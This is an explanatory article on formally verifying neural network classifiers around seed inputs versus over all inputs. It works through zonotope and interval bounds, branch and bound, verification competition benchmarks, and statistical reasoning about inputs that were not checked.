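# Verifying Neural Networks on Seed Inputs and on All Possible Inputs

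## What is checked when a network is verified on a seed input?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, tries to show that none of the infinitely many inputs in a region leads to a bad output. Much of the interest in such proofs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person may see no difference, but the network changes its answer.

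In most published work, the region checked is small and surrounds one known example, called the seed input, such as a picture from a test set. A proof about this region applies only to the inputs inside it, so it is a much weaker claim than global robustness, the family of conditions that cover every possible input.

### The network, the ball and the property

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns one of a fixed set of classes. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the list holds 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, and the classes are the ten digits. The input domain is the set of all such lists, so it includes every greyscale image of that size, even those that look like random noise.

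Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants (an affine step), then usually applies an activation function to each result. The most common activation function in verification research is ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

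Affine steps are easy to reason about, but ReLUs are harder because each has two modes, on and off, depending on the input. Once the mode of every ReLU is known, the whole network reduces to a single affine function, which is simple to check. But a network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N combinations of modes, as *Learning to Split* (2025) points out, so checking them all is impractical for all but very small networks.

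The region around the seed is the perturbation ball, which contains all inputs within a distance ε of the seed. Distance usually means the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change in any single coordinate. With ε = 0.1 on MNIST, every pixel may become brighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range, independently of the others, so the "ball" is a box. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of a digit with a small white dot added to a black corner. A person would barely care about the dot, but it puts the new image at ℓ∞ distance 1 from the original, the maximum possible. The ℓ2 norm, ordinary straight-line distance, suits that kind of change better, since it lets a few pixels change a lot without letting all of them do so.

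Local robustness is the property that the network gives every input in the ball the same class. For a seed x and radius ε,

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: class(x′) = class(x).

A verifier usually works with the margin, which is the score of the class predicted at the seed minus the highest score among the other classes. If the smallest margin anywhere in the ball is above zero, the prediction cannot change there. A positive lower bound on the smallest margin is therefore enough to prove the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the ball. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows that any property built from linear inequalities on the outputs can be checked in the same way, by adding a few layers to the network so that it has a single output that must stay positive.

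Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the rules of the field's annual competition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One "instance" consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Their example is an MNIST classifier with one image and one value of ε. A benchmark might repeat this for 100 images, which gives a separate answer for each of 100 boxes.

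### What a verifier can answer

A verifier returns one of three answers: proved, violated or unknown. "Violated" comes with a counterexample, which is an input in the ball that the network classifies differently from the seed. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. A proof can't be checked as easily, so it is very important that the verifier can be trusted when it returns "proved".

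A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, reaches either a proof or a counterexample. Many useful verifiers are sound but not complete. They sometimes fail to reach an answer on a ball where the network is robust, but they never certify a ball where it isn't. The field takes soundness seriously, as the competition's scoring shows. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

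Even a sound verification method may assume exact real arithmetic, as many do, while the network runs on hardware that rounds. Ladner and colleagues note that whether an input very close to the decision boundary is a counterexample can depend on the numerical details of how the network runs. The verifier DeepZ, presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), accounts for rounding in its proofs by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step.

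The standard way to bound a network's output over infinitely many inputs is over-approximation. The verifier passes a simple shape through the network layer by layer, ensuring at each step that the shape contains every value the network could produce. The final shape then contains all reachable outputs, and possibly others. If the whole shape satisfies the property, so does the network. If part of the shape violates it, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce any of the outputs in that part.

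The simplest shape is a box, which stores only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. This takes little compute but loses the relations between neurons. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that computes x + (−x), which is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and gets [−1, 1].

A zonotope repairs this particular defect. It writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols e₁, e₂ and so on, each free to take any value between −1 and 1. Now x is 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and −x is −0.5 − 0.5e₁, and the sum is exactly 0. Zonotopes pass through affine steps with no loss at all. They also pass exactly through a stable ReLU, one that stays in the same mode over the whole region. Only an unstable ReLU, whose input can be negative or positive within the region, forces an approximation. For an input ranging from l < 0 to u > 0, the rule of Singh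 and colleagues replaces ReLU(x) by a sloping band,

λx + μ + μ·e_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

where e_new is a fresh symbol that accounts for the error. Among the bands a zonotope can express, this one has the smallest area.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a running example with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

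z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), output = z₁ + z₂.

The input domain is the square [0, 1]². The true range of the output on this domain is 0 to 2, which can be found by hand. When x₁ is at least x₂, both ReLUs pass their inputs through, x₂ cancels, and the output is 2x₁. When x₁ is smaller, z₂ is zero and the output is x₁ + x₂.

A verifier bounds the output over the whole square. Intervals give z₁ the range [0, 2] and z₂ the range [0, 1], so the output bound is [0, 3]. An output of 3 is impossible, because z₁ reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and z₂ reaches 1 only at the corner (1, 0). The interval method includes it because it doesn't account for both neurons sharing the same inputs.

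For the zonotope, write x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂. Then

x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, which lies in [0, 2],

x₁ − x₂ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, which lies in [−1, 1].

The sum is never negative, so z₁ is exact. The difference crosses zero, so z₂ needs the band. With l = −1 and u = 1 the rule gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, the same numbers that Albarghouthi derives for this range, and z₂ becomes 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃. Adding z₁ gives

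output = 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃,

which lies in [0, 2.5]. (Athavale and colleagues print [0, 3] for this step, because their example uses an error term of 0.5 where the rule gives 0.25. Their wider band is still sound, only looser.) The zonotope beats the intervals, but it still overshoots the true maximum by 0.5, and the whole of that excess comes from one unstable ReLU.

Next, shrink the region to a ball around a seed. Take the seed (0.5, 0.25) and the radius 0.1, so that x₁ = 0.5 + 0.1e₁ and x₂ = 0.25 + 0.1e₂. The sum x₁ + x₂ stays between 0.55 and 0.95, and the difference x₁ − x₂ stays between 0.05 and 0.45. Neither ReLU changes state anywhere in the ball. The network is therefore just the function 2x₁ there, and the zonotope computes

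output = 1 + 0.2e₁,

which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. This is exact. No approximation took place, because there was nothing to approximate.

To turn this into a robustness question, suppose the network labels an input "low" when the output is below 1.3 and "high" otherwise. The seed has output 1.0, so its class is "low". The zonotope upper bound of 1.2 proves that every other input in the ball is "low" too. Interval analysis bounds the output on the same ball by [0.6, 1.4]. Because 1.4 is above 1.3, a verifier using intervals would have to answer "unknown", even though the network is robust on this ball. The proof does not cover inputs outside the ball. For example, the input (1, 0) has output 2 and is "high".

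The analysis changes from exact to approximate once the radius exceeds 0.125. The difference x₁ − x₂ is 0.25 at the seed and can fall by at most twice the radius, so z₂ becomes unstable beyond that point. At radius 0.2, the true range is [0.6, 1.4] and the zonotope gives roughly [0.55, 1.48]. This loss of precision is mild, but the network has only two ReLUs. In a deep network, each unstable ReLU adds its own error, which carries into later layers.

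### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases. Suppose we want to prove that the output stays below 2.2 over the whole square. The claim is true, but the zonotope bound of 2.5 does not prove it. The looseness comes from z₂, so the verifier splits on its mode, which divides the square along the diagonal x₁ = x₂. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the ReLU passes its input through, the output is 2x₁, and the bound is [0, 2]. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, the ReLU gives zero, the output is x₁ + x₂, and the bound is again [0, 2]. Together the two cases give the true range, which proves the claim.

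| Region | Intervals | Zonotope | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square [0, 1]² | [0, 3] | [0, 2.5] | [0, 2] |
| Whole square, split at x₁ = x₂ | [0, 3] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| Ball of radius 0.2 around (0.5, 0.25) | [0.35, 1.8] | [0.55, 1.48] | [0.6, 1.4] |
| Ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.25) | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.8, 1.2] |

This method is called branch and bound, and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes its usual loop. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved subproblems, which at the start holds only the original question. For each subproblem, it first searches for a counterexample, and if it finds one, it stops and returns "violated". Otherwise it computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the subproblem is resolved. If not, the verifier splits the subproblem in two and adds both halves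 to the list. When the list is empty, the property has been shown to hold.

The two common ways to split are ReLU splitting, which fixes the mode of one neuron, as in the example, and input splitting, which cuts the input region into smaller boxes. On the toy network, cutting the input region at x₁ = 0.5 lowers the upper bound only from 2.5 to about 2.33, so the claim about 2.2 would need more cuts. Input splitting might work better on a network with few inputs and many neurons. De Palma and colleagues prefer ReLU splitting for inputs with many dimensions, where it is more effective.

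Once every ReLU is fixed, nothing is left to approximate, so branch and bound can make an incomplete bounding method complete. But completeness guarantees an answer only given enough time, and the number of subproblems can grow exponentially. In practice, verifiers stop at a time limit and return "unknown", so even a complete verifier can leave many queries unanswered. De Palma and colleagues ran a standard explanation method, which sends a verifier many robustness queries about subsets of an image's pixels, on classifiers with about 230,000 ReLUs. With 60 seconds per query, the method found no counterexample in several hours of computation per image.

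A small ball is easier to verify than a large region because it leaves more ReLUs stable, so the bounds are tighter and fewer splits are needed. Singh and colleagues observed this effect with DeepZ, which creates one new symbol for every unstable ReLU. As ε increases, so do the number of unstable ReLUs and the running time. On a convolutional MNIST network with 34,688 hidden units, trained with a method meant to make robustness provable, the average time per image rose from 5 seconds at ε = 0.1 to 17 seconds at ε = 0.3. The share of properties that DeepZ proved fell from 97% to 37%. Part of that fall may be due to real counterexamples, which a larger ball has more room for, rather than looser bounds. An incomplete verifier like DeepZ cannot separate the two causes.

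### From single balls to a percentage

Researchers usually run the same query on many test inputs and report certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves locally robust at a stated radius. If a network classifies 98 of 100 test images correctly and the verifier proves robustness for 70 of those 98, the certified robust accuracy is 70%. The other 28 may include some images with real counterexamples and some on which the verifier ran out of time.

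*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes certified robust accuracy from robust accuracy, the probability that a random input is both correctly classified and truly robust, whether or not anyone can prove it. On a given test set, certified robust accuracy is at most the share of inputs that are correctly classified and robust, because every "unknown" counts as a failure. It depends on the network, the verifier and the time limit, so a better verifier can raise it even if the network's weights stay the same.

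The radius matters even more, and a network's ordinary accuracy gives little indication of its effect. A certified percentage reported without its radius is close to meaningless. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. (The "seeds" in the title are the numbers that start those choices, not seed inputs.) The networks averaged about 99.5% accuracy. Le and Cao then gave α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that also won the 2026 competition, five minutes for each of 100 test images. On average, it proved robustness for 81.6% of the images at ε = 0.006, 54.3% at 0.007, and 22.3% at 0.008. At 0.007, the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points. These radii are far smaller than those in the DeepZ experiment, probably mostly because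 the networks weren't trained with certification in mind.

### A stable prediction can be wrong

The formula for local robustness compares the network's output on x′ with its output on x, and does not use the true class of x.

In the toy example, the verifier proved that every input within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.25) is classified as "low". If the correct label for that seed were "high", the proof would be the same, and the network would provably give the same wrong label throughout the ball. Brau and colleagues make this point about certificates in general. They argue that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, but that establishing its correctness would require access to the truth at the moment of prediction, which no current method provides.

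Albarghouthi instead requires every input in the ball to receive the seed's labelled class, as do Bunel and colleagues. A misclassified seed then fails verification because it lies in its own ball and is therefore a counterexample. For correctly classified seeds, the two versions of the property are equivalent. Certified robust accuracy has the same effect because it counts only seeds that the network classifies correctly.

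The proof shows that the network gives every image in the ball the seed's class, but only the seed has been labelled. Whether the other images should get that class is a judgement about the radius. If changing each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range leaves a 7 looking like a 7, the judgement is safe. It fails at an ℓ∞ radius of 1 because, as Albarghouthi notes, that ball around a handwritten 7 contains the all-black and all-white images. The ball contains every other image in the domain too, so a network that was provably robust there would classify every image as a 7.

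## Why does verification usually start from seed inputs?

To prove that a network gives the right answer, a verifier needs a definition of the right answer. For most tasks given to neural networks, nobody can write one that covers every input. For example, no formula picks out the greyscale images that show a 7. But people have labelled thousands of images, and it is reasonable to require that the network classify any image almost identical to a labelled 7 as a 7. The labelled image, or seed, therefore determines both which inputs to check and what output to require. It also keeps the region small enough for a proof to be feasible. Even then, a single proof can take many minutes, so researchers often check only some of their seeds.

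### Data in place of a specification

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, call this practice "data as specification". They argue that people turn to machine learning because a task is hard to define precisely, but verification needs a precise definition. They consider seeds a poor solution to this problem. In their view, drawing a small neighbourhood around each data point is a crude way of learning a specification from examples, and the result is "extremely overfitted" because it covers almost nothing beyond those examples. They illustrate this with ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In one type of encounter, the boxes that can be verified around three reference points cover 4.23% of the region that belongs to the advice "weak left".

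*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives a more practical explanation. A designer wants to know whether the network is robust in every relevant ball, but "relevant" has no formal definition, so the balls around a test set serve as an estimate.

Verification uses the seed's label as the right answer for nearby inputs, but the label can be wrong for them. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, measures how often this happens among counterexamples. In one example, the seed is labeled 0 but also looks like a 6, and the network classifies a slightly altered copy as a 6. This violates local robustness, but a person might well agree with the network. The paper calls such a case a false positive.

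Afzal and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 random images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. To avoid judging every counterexample by hand, they used a panel of other classifiers, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10, and accepted any label that about 30% of the panel gave. They then checked the panel's results by hand for one network per dataset, at ε = 0.03. On the MNIST network, the verifier had found 695 counterexamples, and the panel had marked 48 of them as false positives. After checking by hand, they rejected 13 of those 48 and added 44 that the panel had missed, for a total of 79 false positives, or 11.4%. (The paper gives 12.86%, which does not match its own counts.) On the CIFAR-10 network, the same calculation gives 35 out of 615, or 5.7%. They suggest that the rate is higher on MNIST because many handwritten digits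 resemble more than one number.

So on these two networks, it was reasonable to require the seed's label for about 90% or more of the counterexamples. At ε = 0.03, no pixel changes by more than 3% of its range, so most of the exceptions probably come from seeds that were already ambiguous, rather than from balls large enough to include inputs that should have a different label. A larger radius would presumably produce more exceptions.

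Afzal and colleagues also tried to fix this by letting the network give any label that the panel accepted for the seed. On the MNIST network, this cut the false positive rate to 3.2%, but the number of images the verifier could prove robust rose only from 294 to 307. Most of the images with a debatable counterexample also had an indisputable one.

The study did not look for the opposite error, in which a verified ball contains an image that a person would relabel.

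### Why the region is small

A small ball around a seed input is easier to verify because it leaves most ReLUs stable. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen write that the worst-case complexity of complete verification is exponential in the number of unstable ReLUs.

One of their side experiments tested regions larger than a single ball. They used MIPVerify, an older complete verifier that turns each query into an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each unstable ReLU. The test covered 100 images of the digit 0 and a network with 3,604 ReLUs, with ε set to 0.05. They grouped similar images, drew the smallest box that contained all the balls in each group, and used MIPVerify to try to prove the whole box robust at once. After ten hours, it had got through about 75 of the images and had proved at most two balls robust. Checking the balls one by one took about two hours and proved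 95 of them robust.

Verification failed on the boxes because they were much larger than the balls. Even the two most similar images in the MNIST test set differ by 0.33 in at least one pixel, so a box that spans several different zeros contains many images that don't look like any digit. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen blame these extra inputs for the long running times and the failed proofs. Some proofs may have failed because the network's classification really does change within the box, rather than because the bounds were loose.

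### The price of a query

Even small regions can take a long time to verify. MIPVerify took 32 hours on the first 100 MNIST test images, or about 19 minutes per image, with a network of 5,704 ReLUs and ε = 0.03. At that rate, the full test set of 10,000 images would take 133 days. Verifying 100 images on a network with only 500 ReLUs took almost 12 hours.

Newer verifiers that run on graphics processors are much faster, and some researchers do check whole test sets. Ladner and colleagues report that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained to be provably robust, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5%) timed out, and those alone used about 35 days of computing time.

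### What the 2026 competition checked

The annual verification competition has to ration queries more tightly. The time limits of all the queries, or instances, in a benchmark may add up to at most six hours, so a proposer can ask six questions with an hour each, or 100 questions with 3.6 minutes each. The 2025 rules were the same, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, set out. (Two of the 2026 benchmarks have listed budgets of 11.5 and 15 hours, so the organisers evidently allow exceptions.)

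The traffic-sign benchmark shows how few seeds can fit under the cap. It uses three random test images for each of three networks and tries five radii per image. At 480 seconds each, the resulting 45 instances take exactly six hours. The dataset has 43 classes, so at least 40 had no seed for each network. No verifier proved any of the instances, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them.

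VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, had 18 verification instances, with an average of 20 minutes for each. They range from changing one randomly chosen pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18. In the one-pixel instances, very little of the input can vary, which probably helps explain how a verifier can handle a network this large.

Proposers often filter their seeds too, because a benchmark that every tool solves, or that none does, cannot be used to rank the tools. The vision transformer benchmark uses two small attention-based networks and sets ε to 1/255, a single brightness step. Its proposers started from the CIFAR-10 test set. They removed the images for which a strong attack, restarted 1,000 times, found a counterexample, and those that a basic bounding method could already verify. They then kept 100 random images per model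 from the remainder.

The benchmark's proposers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. The competition penalises a false proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample, and this filtering removed most of the images that have one. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances, while another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved and took first place on the benchmark. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers elsewhere in the competition, for wrong results or missing counterexamples, so 123 is the safer figure.

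Other proposers filtered differently. For CIFAR-100, the proposers dropped images that were easy to prove but kept some with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch unsound tools. Kaulen sorted his 60,000 queries by how long α,β-CROWN had taken. For each network, he picked two that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer and three that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the resulting 60. The solved rate on benchmarks like these depends on the filter as well as the verifier, so it doesn't represent the rate for ordinary test images.

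The competition scored 30 benchmarks in 2026. Ladner and colleagues describe 23 of them and were still waiting for descriptions of the other seven. Of the 23, 14 build their queries around known examples and nine do not. Most of the examples are images, and others are sentences, sensor readings from aircraft parts and the load on a power grid. Two of the 14 also include some queries without a seed. The 14 seed-based benchmarks account for 2,478 of 3,223 instances, or 77%. Almost half of those come from one benchmark, SafeNLP, which takes a known sentence, generates variants with the same meaning, and checks the smallest box that contains their numerical representations.

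The nine benchmarks without seeds support the idea that seeds stand in for a missing specification. In each, the proposers could state what the network should do without a labelled example. The ACAS Xu properties set out which advice is acceptable for given ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. The NN4Sys benchmark, about networks that help run databases and video streaming, includes limits on how far a prediction may be off. Two others are synthetic tests of the verifiers themselves, and two more put small ranges of inputs through image generators. Cersyve, a benchmark on safety certificates for control systems, requires its property to hold in the entire state space, in contrast to the usual practice of checking small disturbances around data samples.

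The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN on five benchmarks with seeds and four without.

| Benchmark | Region of each query | Input values | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | around an image | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | around an image | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | around an image | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
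| Traffic signs | around an image | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Vision transformer | around an image | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| ACAS Xu | range of aircraft states | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Drone stability (LSNC) | ring of drone states | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | whole input square | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 100% |
| Cersyve | whole state space | 2 to 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

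The networks with perfect scores in the lower half have between two and six inputs, while the image classifiers have thousands, so these scores do not mean that large regions are easier to verify than small ones. Six of the nine benchmarks without seeds have at most six inputs. Across the whole regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, and more than a third of its answers were counterexamples.

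### Checking seeds in batches

Since many seeds of the same class resemble one another, a verifier might save time by sharing work between them. The box experiment shows that merging the balls at the input does not work. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen merge them deeper in the network. Two images of a 3 may have very different pixels, but their values in the deeper layers tend to be closer together because the network ends up giving both images the same class.

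BaVerLy is built on MIPVerify. It first runs every seed through the network once and records which ReLUs are on. It then forms small groups of seeds that have the same class and similar on-off patterns, with at most four or eight seeds per group in the main experiments. For each group, it computes bounds for every ball separately up to a chosen layer. From that layer on, it runs one joint check of whether any values within any of these bounds can lead to a different class. If none can, every ball in the group is robust. If the solver finds a possible violation, the solution also identifies the ball it belongs to. BaVerLy then checks that ball alone and continues with the rest of the group. As it runs, it learns which group sizes save the most time.

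BaVerLy saves time by analysing the later layers once per group rather than once per ball. On sets of 100 images from a single class, it was 2.3 times as fast as MIPVerify on average. In the best case, it was 4.1 times as fast and cut the total from about 24 hours to 6. On the first 100 test images, which mix the classes and so offer fewer good matches, it was between 1.4 and 2.6 times as fast. For the network with 5,704 ReLUs, the time fell from 32 hours to 12. At that rate, verifying the full MNIST test set would take about 50 days instead of 133.

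Larger sets help because they contain more similar seeds. Going from 10 seeds to 1,000 cut the time per ball by a factor of up to four, but that experiment used ε = 0.00001, a far smaller radius than in the main experiments. All the networks had at most 7,144 ReLUs, and MIPVerify was the only complete verifier in the comparison. It is unclear how much the same idea would speed up a faster tool such as α,β-CROWN.

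Shared certificates, an earlier method by Fischer and colleagues, reuse old proofs for new seeds. The method first verifies the balls around several thousand training images and turns the intermediate results into templates. A template is a region of values at some inner layer from which the network provably reaches a particular class. The verifier propagates each new ball through the network as usual, but stops early if the resulting shape fits inside a template. Building the templates takes hours, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report a best speed-up of 1.21 times. The method also works only with incomplete verifiers. On one network, BaVerLy proved 69 of 88 balls robust, while the kind of bounding that shared certificates rely on could prove only 56.

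Both methods reduce the computation per seed, but the guarantee is still local. When BaVerLy proves a group of four balls, it proves a separate statement about each seed and nothing about the images between them, because the joint query covers only values within the bounds of one of the four balls. A template covers more than the balls it came from, because it settles the class of any input whose values fall inside it. But the verifier has to run the early layers on a new input or its ball to see whether the template applies, so each new seed still needs its own check. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen state that there is no guarantee for unseen balls. Proving all 10,000 balls of radius 0.03 around the MNIST test images would still leave gaps between them, because the closest two seeds are 0.33 apart and no two balls would touch.

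## What do verified seeds show about inputs that were not checked?

Verifying a seed proves nothing about inputs outside its ball. It may still be evidence about them, just as an opinion poll is evidence about people who weren't polled. The strength of that evidence depends on where the seeds came from and who chooses the next input.

### How much of the domain the balls fill

The input domain for MNIST is a cube with 784 dimensions and volume 1. A ball of radius ε = 0.1 lets each pixel vary over an interval at most 0.2 wide. Its volume is therefore at most

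0.2^784 ≈ 10^−548.

The balls around all 10,000 test images together fill at most about 10^−544 of the domain. The true fraction is lower because most pixels in an MNIST image are black and can only get brighter, which halves their interval.

This figure is so small because the network has so many inputs. In the square domain of the toy network with two inputs, a ball of radius 0.1 fills up to 4% of the area, and 25 such balls can tile the whole square. With 784 inputs, the same tiling takes 5^784 balls, or about 10^548. A larger radius doesn't help much, because 10,000 balls would need a radius of at least 0.49 to fill even half of the cube, and at that radius a white digit on a black background can fade to an almost uniform grey.

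Nearly all of this volume, however, is noise. An image whose pixels take random values looks like static, and nobody will ask the network to read it. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reject the uniform distribution over all inputs because, they argue, it doesn't correspond to meaningful inputs and the counterexamples it turns up may be meaningless too. Volume is therefore the wrong measure of a network's average performance, and a better one weights each input by how often it occurs in use.

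The balls verified around seeds cover very few other real inputs. The closest two MNIST test images are 0.33 apart, so verifying any 9,999 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.1 would leave the remaining one outside every ball. A newly written digit would almost certainly lie outside them too. The proofs therefore hardly ever apply to the next real input, and the seeds provide evidence about it only as a sample of real inputs.

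### Seeds as a random sample

Suppose the network is fixed and somebody draws n seeds independently from the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs that the network will meet in use. The verifier checks each seed at the same radius, and each seed either passes or fails. Let p be the probability that a fresh input from the same distribution would pass. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results can stray from its expected value, gives

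P(|observed share − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

For n = 10,000, the right-hand side equals 5% when t is 0.0136. If 7,000 of 10,000 seeds pass, we can be 95% confident that between 68.6% and 71.4% of future inputs would pass. The formula doesn't include the number of pixels or the size of the network, so the tiny volume of the balls doesn't affect this range.

This result is useful because each pass is a proof about a whole ball of inputs, so it covers the worst perturbation of a typical input, which ordinary test accuracy does not. But it gives only the share of inputs that pass. To find out whether a particular new input is among the 70%, someone has to run the verifier on it.

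Halving the margin of error takes four times as many seeds. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives the same rate for classifiers that return only labels. An error of t requires about 1/t² sampled points, plus further queries around each point.

If each input fails with probability p, then n independent seeds all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if all n seeds pass, we can rule out failure rates above 3/n with 95% confidence.

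| Seeds | Margin of error on the certified share | Highest plausible failure rate if no seed fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.36 points | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 points | 0.0003% |
| 3,000,000,000 | 0.0025 points | 0.0000001% (10^−9) |

At a failure rate of 0.03%, a camera system that classifies ten images per second would have about 11 of its 36,000 classifications an hour fall in the unproved part. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion seeds. That is 95 years of computing at one second per seed, and more than 100,000 years at the 19 minutes per image that MIPVerify needed on its largest MNIST network. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso expect plain sampling to need a prohibitive number of samples for rare failures,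 and they suggest using symbolic analysis of the network to reduce that number.

The 3/n rule also needs a clean record, which verification rarely produces, since timeouts count as failures.

### Where the inference breaks

Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee about unchecked inputs if the seeds were not drawn at random. Benchmark designers often drop seeds that are too easy or too hard, and the pass rate then describes only the seeds they kept. Suppose a designer starts with 1,000 images, removes 700 that a basic method can prove and 100 that an attack can break, and keeps the other 200. If the verifier proves 123 of those, the pass rate on the benchmark is 61.5%, but the share proved among all 1,000 images is 82.3%. If the basic method had proved 100 images and the attack had broken 700, the pass rate would still be 61.5%, but the overall share would be 22.3%. Seeds that depend on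 each other cause a related problem, because 10,000 video frames from one drive contain far less information than 10,000 frames from different drives.

Distribution shift means that the inputs in use differ from those the seeds represent. Mu and Lim (2025) note in a footnote to *Get Global Guarantees* that MNIST is an unbiased sample only of digits written by American employees and high school students. A bank in another country that reads cheques with an MNIST network has no sample of its own customers' handwriting. If 5% of its customers' digits are in a style missing from the test set, the certified share among those customers could be up to five points lower than the test set suggests. More MNIST seeds would not reveal this, because they would come from the wrong population.

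The inference fails in a more basic way when an attacker can choose the starting input. The certified share covers only an attacker who receives an ordinary input at random and may change it by at most ε. If 99.97% of inputs pass, an attacker who chooses the input can search among the other 0.03%, however rarely those inputs occur in normal use. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker also doesn't have to stay within ε. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness among the security risks of certification, because certificates can do less than their presentation suggests.

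### Wider guarantees from samples

Several methods use samples to derive guarantees about the whole distribution. They differ in what they treat as random, which largely determines how useful each guarantee is.

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, stay close to ordinary seed verification. They draw independent inputs from the data distribution and measure each input's distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. They also record the network's confidence in the predicted class, a value between 0 and 1. One can then pick any radius and confidence threshold, and the counterexamples are the inputs whose confidence reaches the threshold but whose distance falls short of the radius. On a chart of distance against confidence, the counterexamples fill a corner-shaped region for every choice of radius and threshold.

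Learning theory gives the number of random points needed to hit every such region that holds more than a given share of the distribution. That number depends on the shape of the regions, so it is the same for small and very large networks. For regions that hold at least 1% of inputs, the formula gives about 6,500 points for 95% confidence of hitting all of them. The 3/n rule needs only 300, but it applies to one radius and one threshold fixed in advance. The larger sample lets users choose both after seeing the results.

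If the sample contains no counterexample for the chosen pair, fewer than 1% of all inputs are both confident and fragile. The share among confident inputs can be higher. If only a tenth of inputs reach the threshold, the bound for that tenth is 10%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 80,000 samples. The guarantee also depends on the tool that measures the distances. Blohm and colleagues allow either a verifier or an attack, but an attack may miss the nearest counterexample, so with an attack the bound covers only the failures that this attack would find.

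Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, change the property itself. They consider local robustness too weak a guarantee and global robustness too strong for most real networks to satisfy. Their alternative, probabilistic robustness, draws two inputs x and x′ at random from the input distribution and requires

P(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k·‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − τ.

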